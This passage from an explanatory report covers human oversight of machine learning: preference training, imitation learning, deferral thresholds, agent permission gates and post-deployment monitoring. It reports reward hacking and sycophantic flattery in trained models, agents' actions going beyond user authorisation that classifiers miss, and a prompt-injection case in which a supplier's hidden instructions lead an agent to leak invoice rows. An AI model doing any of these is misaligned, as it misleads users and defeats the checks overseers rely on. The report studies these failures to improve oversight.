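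With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 means that training has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. The probability of a long answer is the product of many word probabilities, so an advantage of about 10% per word over 100 words is enough to produce a factor this large.

In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, which are small by current standards, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF at summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DPO saves computing and engineering work, but people still have to make the comparisons.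 It usually learns from a fixed batch of them, so no rater sees the answers the model gives later in training.

### When imitation goes off the track

Comparisons work poorly when a robot can barely do the task, because both clips then show it failing. Demonstrating the task often makes more sense. There is little guidance on when to switch from one method to the other. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) noted in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* that researchers had proposed many kinds of human input but had seldom discussed how they compare.

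In *imitation learning*, the computer records what an expert sees and does, then trains a *policy* to do the same. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. The first stage of RLHF is imitation learning with text. Imitation learning is harder for a robot or a vehicle because each action changes the policy's next input.

A policy trained only on expert demonstrations may not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two examples from video games. In a racing game on a track that floats in space, a policy learned from a human expert's laps to steer using the images on the screen. It kept falling off the track, and more expert laps did not help because they were all very similar and did not show it how to recover. In a Super Mario game, the expert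 was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that imitated it sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle, because it had no example of what to do there.

*DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing examples. The expert drives first, and a policy learns from those laps. Then the policy drives, and the expert gives the correct steering for each situation it reached, including the bad ones. The computer adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

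Ross and colleagues also compared the guarantees for the two methods. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's. With plain imitation, the policy can make up to T²ε extra mistakes, because an error at any step can spoil all the steps after it. With DAgger, the limit is uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a 50-step task with ε at 1% and u at 1, the limits are:

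- *Plain imitation:* 50² × 0.01 = 25 mistakes, which is half the task.
- *DAgger:* 1 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 mistakes, plus the constant.

If the task doubles to 100 steps, the first figure grows fourfold, to 100, and the second only doubles, to 1.

These figures are worst-case limits, and the comparison favors DAgger more than it appears to. The theorem requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, and a loss function with certain mathematical properties. Its ε is also a different quantity from the one for plain imitation. It is the error of the best single policy over all the situations that the learners reached, which are probably harder than those in the expert's laps. Finally, u is small only if the expert could recover from a mistake. The racing game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, but nobody can undo dropping a glass. In the worst case, u is as large as T, and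 DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation.

### Taking over from a robot

DAgger lets the learner carry on with its mistakes while the expert labels them, which is acceptable in a game but can be expensive with a real robot arm. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes later methods that changed this, such as HG-DAgger, in which the supervisor decides when to take control and the policy imitates what the supervisor then does. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes the usual routine in current work, in which the policy moves the robot until it gets stuck or seems about to fail, and a supervisor then takes over with a hand-held controller. In the first section's terms, this supervisor is on the loop, but takes over to teach the robot as well as to prevent damage.

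*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, one of the best-known systems of this kind. An operator first spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These examples train a classifier to recognise from camera images when the task is done, and its output serves as the reward. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the robot practises, and the operator steps in to correct it when necessary. The software draws half of each training batch from a store of demonstrations and human corrections, and the other half from a store of everything that happened during practice.

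HIL-SERL treats a correction as useful experience and doesn't require the policy to copy it, so the policy can discover something better than what the operator did. Luo, Xu and colleagues compared it with imitation. For most tasks the comparison was with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice runs and a similar number of takeovers. These are some of the results, each from 100 attempts per task:

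| Task | Hours of training | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. A person had to be available throughout the training, but took control less often as it progressed and not at all by the end. Even with 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which could be too high for a production line.

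Luo, Xu and colleagues also tested how much the corrections mattered. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard. It still learned to flip an object in a pan every time without corrections. For another task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the team used only demonstrations, because a person can't usefully take over in the middle of a whip stroke. Corrections therefore seem to help most in slow, precise work, where a person has time to see a mistake coming.

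HIL-SERL did much worse in a newer comparison. In *ReF-HIL*, a separate team (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five tasks with their own robot. It succeeded in only 0 to 16.7% of attempts and did worse than HG-DAgger on every task, while the team's own method reached 91.7 to 100%. Teams have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Training time may also have played a part, since the new method needed only 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success, and most of the original HIL-SERL runs lasted longer. Whatever the cause, the perfect scores in the table are a poor guide to how HIL-SERL will do on another robot with other tasks.

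Human corrections vary in quality. Humanoid robots are hard to steer, so *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of them as a mixture of good and bad teaching. In *BEE* (2026), people may correct a movement consistently in one direction and haphazardly in another, so the method keeps the policy close to the human only where corrections are consistent. It reports an average success rate of 91.2%, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested a policy that was continually pulled towards human-like actions during training. It succeeded 45% of the time after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% for a policy trained without that pull. They ran each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

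An operator's takeover can also supply a comparison between the movement the robot had planned and what the operator did instead. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses these pairs to train the policy to prefer the operator's version.

### When the reward is wrong

A reward model can have the same problem as the kart. It learns from answers written by an earlier version of the main model, and as training goes on, the main model produces answers unlike any that people compared. Some of these will get scores that are too high, and reinforcement learning then makes them more likely. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* lists this *reward hacking* among the documented failures of RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026) describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real goal and mentions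 a bias related to answer length as one complication.

The penalty on moving too far helps, and so does collecting new comparisons during training, which Christiano and colleagues found stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This is essentially DAgger's remedy, because people judge what the model does now instead of what it did at the start. Ouyang and colleagues' method also allows repeated rounds of comparisons, although most of theirs came from models that had only been through the imitation stage.

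New comparisons don't help if the raters choose badly. Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two long programs, one of which contains a subtle error. If the faulty program has clearer comments, the rater may well prefer it, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats this choice the same as a well-informed one. Adding raters with the same limits makes the reward model more confident in the same mistake. The problem should get worse as models take on work that few people can check.

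Raters may also like being agreed with. If a user states something false, one answer might correct it and another might politely agree. If raters choose the agreeable answer even slightly more often, the reward model gives agreement a higher score, and the main model learns to flatter. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too agreeable, an incident that a later section describes.

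Instructions to raters also affect what a model learns. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, but for the final evaluation, they asked for truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model had therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one they used to judge the result. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

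### How much human judgment is left?

Developers have found two main substitutes for raters. One is *AI feedback*, in which a language model judges the answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and these critiques replace human comparisons. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* points out that this requires less human labelling but makes the model's behaviour depend on how good the principles are. AI judges can also have consistent biases, like the language models in the previous section that flagged too many comments about border control.

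The other substitute is a reward based on an automatic check. If a maths problem has a known answer or a program comes with tests, software can decide whether the output is right without predicting what a rater would prefer. Lambert calls this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* and describes it as the newest of the three main ways to train a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The other two are imitation of good answers and preference training. He describes RLHF, which attracted most of the attention in early 2023, as "now just one piece" of the process.

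Checked rewards and AI feedback have replaced much of the human feedback in training, but not all of it, and the extent depends on the task. Checked rewards have taken over much of the training for problems with verifiable answers. RLHF and related methods still dominate preference training, which shapes tone, style and other qualities that are hard to test. AI feedback replaces some of the human comparisons in preference training, but any exact percentage would be a guess because, as Lambert notes, large companies often keep their latest research hidden.

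Automatic rewards often rely on judgments people made earlier. HIL-SERL's classifier checks every practice attempt automatically, but it learned what success looks like from examples a person collected in about five minutes. If the classifier accepts a plug that is only halfway in, the robot will learn to leave plugs halfway in, unless the operator notices and adds new examples. Robotics researchers are now trying to automate the takeovers too. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learned system decides when to interrupt the robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a person remains as a safety backstop.

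## When should a deployed system stop and ask a person?

A water company that uses a trained model to sort photographs of its pipes could let the software act on every answer or have a person look at every photograph, but most organisations want something in between. One option is deferral, in which the system decides most cases alone and passes to a person the ones it is more likely to get wrong. A driverless car that asks remote staff for help does much the same. Another is an approval gate, which makes the system wait for consent before certain actions, however confident it is. With either option, the person is strictly in the loop only for the cases that reach them.

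### A threshold based on costs

Many deferral rules start from one that C. K. Chow published in 1970. According to *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), *Chow's rule* is to reject a case, which here means giving it to a person, when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from rejecting. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), adds that the loss from rejecting must be smaller than the loss from an error, because otherwise the system might as well always answer.

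Suppose a wrong answer costs the company $100, a review costs $5, and the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong. If the model's probability of being right is p, the expected costs are:

- *The model decides:* (1 − p) × 100.
- *A person decides:* 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7.

The system should defer when p is below 93%, because 100(1 − p) is then more than 7. At 90%, the model's answer costs $10 on average, so a review saves $3. At 99%, it costs $1 on average, so a review wastes $6. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the threshold would be 95%.

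Some mistakes usually cost more than others. Suppose missing a crack in a pipe costs $100, a needless repair visit costs $10, and the probability of a crack is q. Clearing the pipe then costs 100q dollars on average, and sending a repair crew costs 10(1 − q). A review costs $5, plus the average cost of mistakes by a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time. The cheapest choice is to clear the pipe when q is below about 5%, send the crew when it is above about 41%, and ask a person in between.

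### What breaks the rule

The threshold only works if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model is *calibrated* if it is right about 93% of the time when it gives a probability of 93%, and likewise for other probabilities. Many models are overconfident. If a model gives 95% to a group of photographs and gets only 85% of them right, the system will decide those cases without review at an average cost of $15 each, when a review would have cost $7. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, and cites work in which his rule did badly when the estimates were far from the true values. The TikTok classifiers described earlier were sometimes highly confident when they were wrong, so they would cause the same problem.

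*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision to ask a person depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. With a threshold of 93%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 95% or 99%. The probabilities therefore don't have to be accurate everywhere, and a team can concentrate its checks on labelled cases near the threshold.

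The right probabilities are harder to learn after deployment, because the company finds out whether an answer was right only if it sent the case to a reviewer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with language models that answer questions. One way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how many answers agree, although it can repeat the same mistake. If a few lucky reviews make one level of agreement look reliable, the system starts accepting answers at that level and gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate. The paper's method avoids this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy. In a run of 50,000 questions, the formula would need about 182 correct answers in a row at one level of agreement before it put the model's accuracy there at 93%.

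If the reviewer's 2% error rate comes from a test on ordinary photographs, it probably doesn't apply to the blurred and ambiguous ones that the system defers. If the reviewer gets 10% of those wrong, a review costs $5 + $10 = $15, and the threshold should fall to 85%. A system that still uses 93% will send the reviewer every case between 85% and 93% and lose money on each. The company therefore has to measure the reviewer's errors on deferred cases by getting the right answers some other way, such as digging up a sample of pipes.

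Staff may also get more cases than they can review. If 200 photographs a day fall below the threshold and staff can review 120, the backlog grows by 80 a day. To account for this, Saketos and colleagues add the cost of waiting to the cost of a review. Suppose staff finish one case every ten minutes and each ten minutes of delay costs $0.50 per case. A photograph that joins a queue of ten adds $5 in waiting costs, which raises the cost of a review from $7 to $12 and lowers the threshold to 88%. Their full calculation also counts the delay to cases that have not yet arrived. When the queue is full, the system has to decide without a person, even if its confidence is low.

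Lowering the threshold shortens the queue but does not make the model more accurate. The company then accepts errors that would be worth paying more staff to catch. The method also assumes that experts are always right, however busy they are. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets the reviewer's accuracy change with the number of cases already handled, and sets lower and upper limits on how many cases the reviewer gets.

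### Fitting the model to a particular reviewer

A reviewer's error rate can also vary by type of case. Suppose the model is right on 90% of both crack and corrosion photographs, while the reviewer is right on 99% of the cracks and 80% of the corrosion. Including expected errors, a review costs $5 + $1 = $6 for cracks and $5 + $20 = $25 for corrosion, compared with $10 for the model's answer to either. The system should send this reviewer the cracks and use the model's answers for corrosion, even though the model is equally likely to be wrong on both.

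*Learning to defer* finds such a division of work through training. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 framed deferral as a way to make the human and the model more accurate together. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated training the model and the hand-over rule as a single problem. Each training example needs the correct label and the reviewer's answer. If the system keeps an example, it receives a penalty for any mistake by the model. If it hands the example over, it receives a penalty for the review itself and for any mistake by the reviewer. Training adjusts both the model and the rule to reduce the total penalty.

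Because training doesn't penalise the model for mistakes on examples that go to the reviewer, the model can specialise in the others. If the reviewer is excellent at identifying cracks, the model may end up worse at it than one trained to work alone. The two perform better as a team, but the model is a poor substitute when the reviewer is away. If a new reviewer had different strengths, the system would need new data and probably a new hand-over rule.

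The method usually treats the reviewer's accuracy as fixed, whichever cases the system sends. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption. They first showed that three deferral methods can produce very lopsided sets of cases. On a collection of tweets, making one category rare in the training data raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90%.

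They then recruited people online to sort galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth, and analysed the answers of 226 of them. Each person saw 150 images that a deferral method had passed on. One group got an even mix, one got 90% smooth images and one got 90% non-smooth, all drawn from the same two pools. People did worse on whichever kind they saw most. The group with mostly smooth images classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the even group and 79% in the group with mostly non-smooth images. Across all images, the even group was right 75% of the time and the other two 65% and 66%.

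This is the opposite of what happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss the rare item. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a fairly even mix, so they doubted themselves after a long run of identical answers and wrongly switched. In the groups given a lopsided mix, switches were more often wrong after longer runs, which fits this explanation, though the analysis was exploratory. The participants weren't specialists, and nobody told them what mix to expect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix of deferred cases may be lopsided, and trained staff who know this might do better. The result still makes it harder for the water company to choose a threshold, because changing the threshold changes the mix of cases, which may change the error rate that the company used to set it.

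### Sorting an agent's actions

An AI agent that edits code or handles email takes many actions in a row, and its designers seldom have a reliable probability that each one is right. Permission rules therefore depend mostly on how bad a mistake would be, which the earlier arithmetic supports. If a mistake costs E dollars, and a review costs $5 and is wrong 2% of the time as before, the system should ask when p, the probability that its action is right, is below 0.98 − 5/E. For a $5 mistake the threshold is below zero, so asking is never worthwhile. For a $10,000 mistake it is 97.95%, just under the reviewer's 98% accuracy.

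An action that can be undone usually has a small E. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement that classifies actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Rules block some dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a setting called *auto mode* that sorts actions in a similar way. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review the changes through version control (software that keeps earlier copies). An automatic classifier, instead of a person, checks most other actions, including commands and web requests. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works in a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to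 act outside it.

The same command can be harmless in one situation and destructive in another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending code to an online repository, which is routine if the repository is private but may be a leak if it is public. An approval prompt that shows only the command can also hide its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a request to run a script called setup.py looks ordinary, but approving it authorises any code in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

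### What approval rates reveal about attention

Repeated permission requests can make people pay less attention to each one, a problem commonly called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic reported in the earlier of its two posts that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

A high approval rate does not prove that people were inattentive. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user and someone who rejects three at random both approve 97. Most requests are probably harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these 720, or 99%. The 39% for plans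 is hard to compare with the 3% for single requests, because people can reject a plan for reasons of taste as well as safety.

To measure how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

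These results come from a company explaining why it was making automatic checks the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click. Still, real users would have to be several times as careful as the testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

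Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, looked at how supervision changes with experience. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action about 20% of the time, and users with 750 or more sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, up from 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which would make them supervisors on the loop.

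The figures don't measure how closely users watch, however. Users may interrupt because they caught a dangerous action or because they thought of a better idea. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before 750 sessions. The study, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the change may be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly warns that users may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

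### Every step, or only the consequential ones?

The best argument for asking at every step is that nobody has to decide in advance which steps are dangerous. The user can also correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. But most people find checking every step tedious, and one participant in a study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), *When Should Users Check?*, would rather have done the task alone.

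Where mistakes can be undone, checking at intervals usually saves time. Suppose each step takes 20 seconds, the agent goes wrong on 2% of steps, and a check takes 20 seconds. A mistake spoils the work up to the next check, which is about half the interval on average. Checking every k steps then adds about 20/k + 0.02 × 20 × k/2 seconds per step. For a task of 30 steps, the added time is:

- *A check at every step:* about 20 seconds per step.
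- *A check every ten steps:* 4 seconds per step.
- *A single check at the end:* 6.7 seconds per step.

Zhou and colleagues used a more detailed model of this kind to choose when to check, and tested it with 48 people. Tasks took 13.54% less time than with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred this approach. The experiment did not compare it with checking at every step.

This calculation doesn't apply to a payment or an email, which the agent can't take back. Those actions need a person's approval just before the agent takes them. The reason to ask only then is that people have limited attention. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that better prompts take longer to read. Their 80 volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

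| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

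The advantage of the last version over the full log could be due to chance. The difference between the short description and the last version is much larger, but the last version took twice as long to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take nearly two hours, while ten would take less than six minutes. Real users might also be less alert than these volunteers, since far fewer than half of the requests they review are unsafe.

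The same study describes a weakness of gates. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, then ask to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine in a short approval prompt. Asking at every step would let the user notice the copying, but only if they were still reading closely and remembered their limit. Hossain and colleagues have the software track what went into each file and show this at the gate. Even so, when the violation depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the organised version.

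A system can also ask less often by having a person approve its plan at the start. This lets people object while changes are easy to make, but Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, though it may not be.

Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little control. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used automatic checks by default. The agent goes back to asking for manual approval if these checks block three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

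A person then sees few of the agent's actions, so a lot depends on the classifier. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its authorisation, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security. Both companies' reviewers probably do better than a tired user, but Anthropic concedes that a user who reads every request carefully may be worse off with its classifier. The company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running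 auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but goes back to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams.

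## How do people monitor and correct a system after deployment?

However well the water company sets its threshold, its model will sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose it labels a photograph of a pipe joint "no damage" with 96% confidence, and the software closes the inspection. An inspector reviewing the day's closed inspections notices a thin dark line beside the joint and *overrides* the model, changing the answer to "crack", which sends out a repair crew. The inspector is on the loop because the inspection would have stayed closed without the override.

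The software should then log the photograph, the version of the model, its answer and confidence, the threshold in force, the inspector's answer and reason, and eventually what the crew found. It also has to log the answers the inspector accepted, because overrides alone aren't enough to calculate an error rate. Keeping the original output is especially important with language models, which can answer the same request differently each time, so an engineer who repeats the request may not see the mistake. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects monitoring problems from three workshops and 87 papers. One is that the parts of a system often run on many computers and keep separate records, which makes it hard to piece together what happened.

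Next, someone has to find the cause. An engineer searches the log and finds 14 similar overrides in a month, 12 of them on photographs from a new camera whose bright lamp washes out thin cracks. The company could respond in three ways:

- *Change a rule.* The software sends every photograph from the new camera to an inspector. This can start the same day, but the company pays for a review each time.
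- *Change a threshold.* The software closes an inspection only at a higher confidence. This helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and a threshold of 95% would have let this photograph through.
- *Change the model.* The company labels photographs from the new camera and retrains. This takes longest, but it is the only one of these changes that could teach the model to recognise the cracks.

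A change can also break something that worked. Suppose the retrained model corrects 30 of the old model's mistakes on 2,000 labelled photographs but makes 18 new mistakes. It is better overall, but the company may not want it if most of the new mistakes are missed cracks in its oldest pipes. If the model passes the test, the company can release it in one district first and keep the old version in case it needs to switch back.

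### Who decides that a correction becomes training data?

The inspector's override fixed one inspection, but the model will probably give the same wrong answer for the next photograph from the same camera. Inspectors could correct such answers for years without improving the model, because a correction affects later outputs only if someone uses it to change the system.

Who can retrain a model on people's corrections depends on who controls it. Baum and Laux use two terms from the EU's AI Act. The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The *deployer* uses it under its own authority. If the water company built its own model, it is both, and its staff can decide which corrections to train on. If it bought the model, it can usually add a rule or adjust a setting, but the provider decides whether to retrain, and may never see the corrections.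 Rao and colleagues mention that activity logs can contain personal data, which a company may not legally be able to share without consent.

Some overrides may be unsuitable for training. The inspector may have mistaken a shadow for a crack, or may be following a local policy that would be wrong elsewhere. If the public can submit corrections, someone may submit false ones on purpose. The company could therefore train on a correction only after a second inspector agrees or the repair crew confirms the crack.

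### Detecting drift

The new camera is an example of *drift*, a change in the data or surroundings after training that makes a model less accurate. The company can look for drift in the inputs, the outputs or the error rate.

Checking inputs means comparing recent photographs with the training photographs, for example by brightness or pipe material. Checking outputs means tracking how often the model gives each answer. Suppose it normally labels 4% of photographs "crack". In a week with 1,000 photographs, the average would be 40, and if nothing has changed, the count will usually fall between about 28 and 52. A count of 65 strongly suggests that something has changed, but the cause could be a hard frost that cracked more pipes, in which case the model is working properly.

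Conversely, if the company adopts a stricter standard that counts hairline cracks as damage, the photographs and the model's answers look the same as before, but more of the answers are wrong. The team would notice this only by comparing the model's answers with correct ones for recent cases. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers are often late, expensive or impossible to get after deployment, so many teams have to rely on the weaker signs.

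Teams also have to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. A company that tracks 20 measures a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, will get a false alarm about every five days, and staff may learn to ignore them. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they lacked agreed baselines and thresholds. Some also asked what happens to drift monitoring when people act on its results more often. Each time engineers change the model, the old baseline becomes less reliable for judging what is normal.

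### What a random audit can find

The most direct way to estimate an error rate is to choose outputs at random and check whether they were right. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong and an inspector checks 200 of them. The inspector will find 200 × 0.01 = 2 errors on average. The chance of finding none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the chance of finding five or more is about 5%. A manager may therefore see no errors one month and five the next even though the system hasn't changed.

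An audit that finds no errors still limits how high the error rate is likely to be. If 1.5% of outputs were wrong, 200 checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time, so a rate much higher than 1.5% is unlikely. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when the rate is 1%, an inspector would have to check about 300 outputs. Noticing a change is harder. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, an inspector who checks 200 outputs will still find two errors or fewer about 24% of the time. Estimating a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 checks.

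These figures assume that the inspector recognises every error. An inspector who misses half of them will find only one error in 200 on average, and will find none about 37% of the time.

Audits can find more errors by concentrating on doubtful cases, as long as the company corrects for this when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose a model gave 9,000 answers with high confidence and 1,000 with low confidence, and an inspector checks 100 of each, finding one error in the first group and six in the second. That is 7 errors in 200, or 3.5%, but low-confidence answers make up half of the sample and only a tenth of all answers. A better estimate is 1% of 9,000 plus 6% of 1,000, which is 150 errors in 10,000 answers, or 1.5%. An audit of only the doubtful cases would miss the estimated 90 errors in the high-confidence group, although that number is very uncertain because the inspector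 found only one error there.

### How feedback misleads

Random audits supply a minority of the labels that a deployed system collects. Many come from the cases that the system passes to a person, and these cases leave its confident mistakes unlabelled, as the previous section explained.

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 600, and 30 of those borrowers fail to repay. The default rate among borrowers is 5%, but nobody knows what the 400 rejected applicants would have done. If all of them would have repaid, the rate for all applicants would be 3%, and if none would have, it would be 43%. This problem is called *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns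 what the defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found examples in medical testing, hiring, child welfare, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

Retraining can then preserve a mistake. If the bank's model wrongly treats people with short credit histories as bad risks, the bank rejects them and gets no repayment records that could correct the model. The model may still look accurate on the approved loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research in which tests on approved applicants gave misleading results about accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

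Lenders often try to fill the gap by estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that this *reject inference* can fill in missing outcomes or give some known cases more weight. A simple version assumes that rejected applicants would repay as often as accepted ones with similar records. This assumption fails if loan officers rejected people for good reasons they didn't record. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 test by Crook and Banasik, who found that the assumption held only under narrow conditions.

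Comparing decision-makers gives better evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one loan officer might approve an applicant whom another would reject. Suppose a bank assigns applications to officers at random. For every 1,000 applicants, a strict officer approves 500, 15 of whom default, and a lenient officer approves 700, 42 of whom default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, plus 200 more, those extra 200 account for 27 defaults, a rate of 13.5%. The bank can now estimate the default rate for these 200 applicants whom the strict officer would reject, but not for the 300 whom both would reject.

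To learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, a bank would have to approve a few at random and accept some losses. Rejections are easier to check in other fields, such as trading. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* follows up on trades that an algorithm declined, which works because market prices are available whether or not the algorithm trades.

Supervisors who copy the model's answers create a different problem. They label every case, but many of the labels are not independent. Suppose 100 of the model's 1,000 answers are wrong. An inspector studies 200 answers chosen at random, corrects the roughly 20 errors among them, and accepts the other 800 without looking. The log then contains about 20 overrides, so the model appears to be about 98% accurate when its true accuracy was 90%. The log also contains about 80 wrong answers that the inspector approved, and if the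 company trains on it, the model learns to repeat those mistakes. The company can estimate how much copying occurs by having inspectors label a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

User ratings have their own biases. One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. With ChatGPT, a bias towards answers that people liked caused trouble.

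OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a flawed update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and had made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree too much. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

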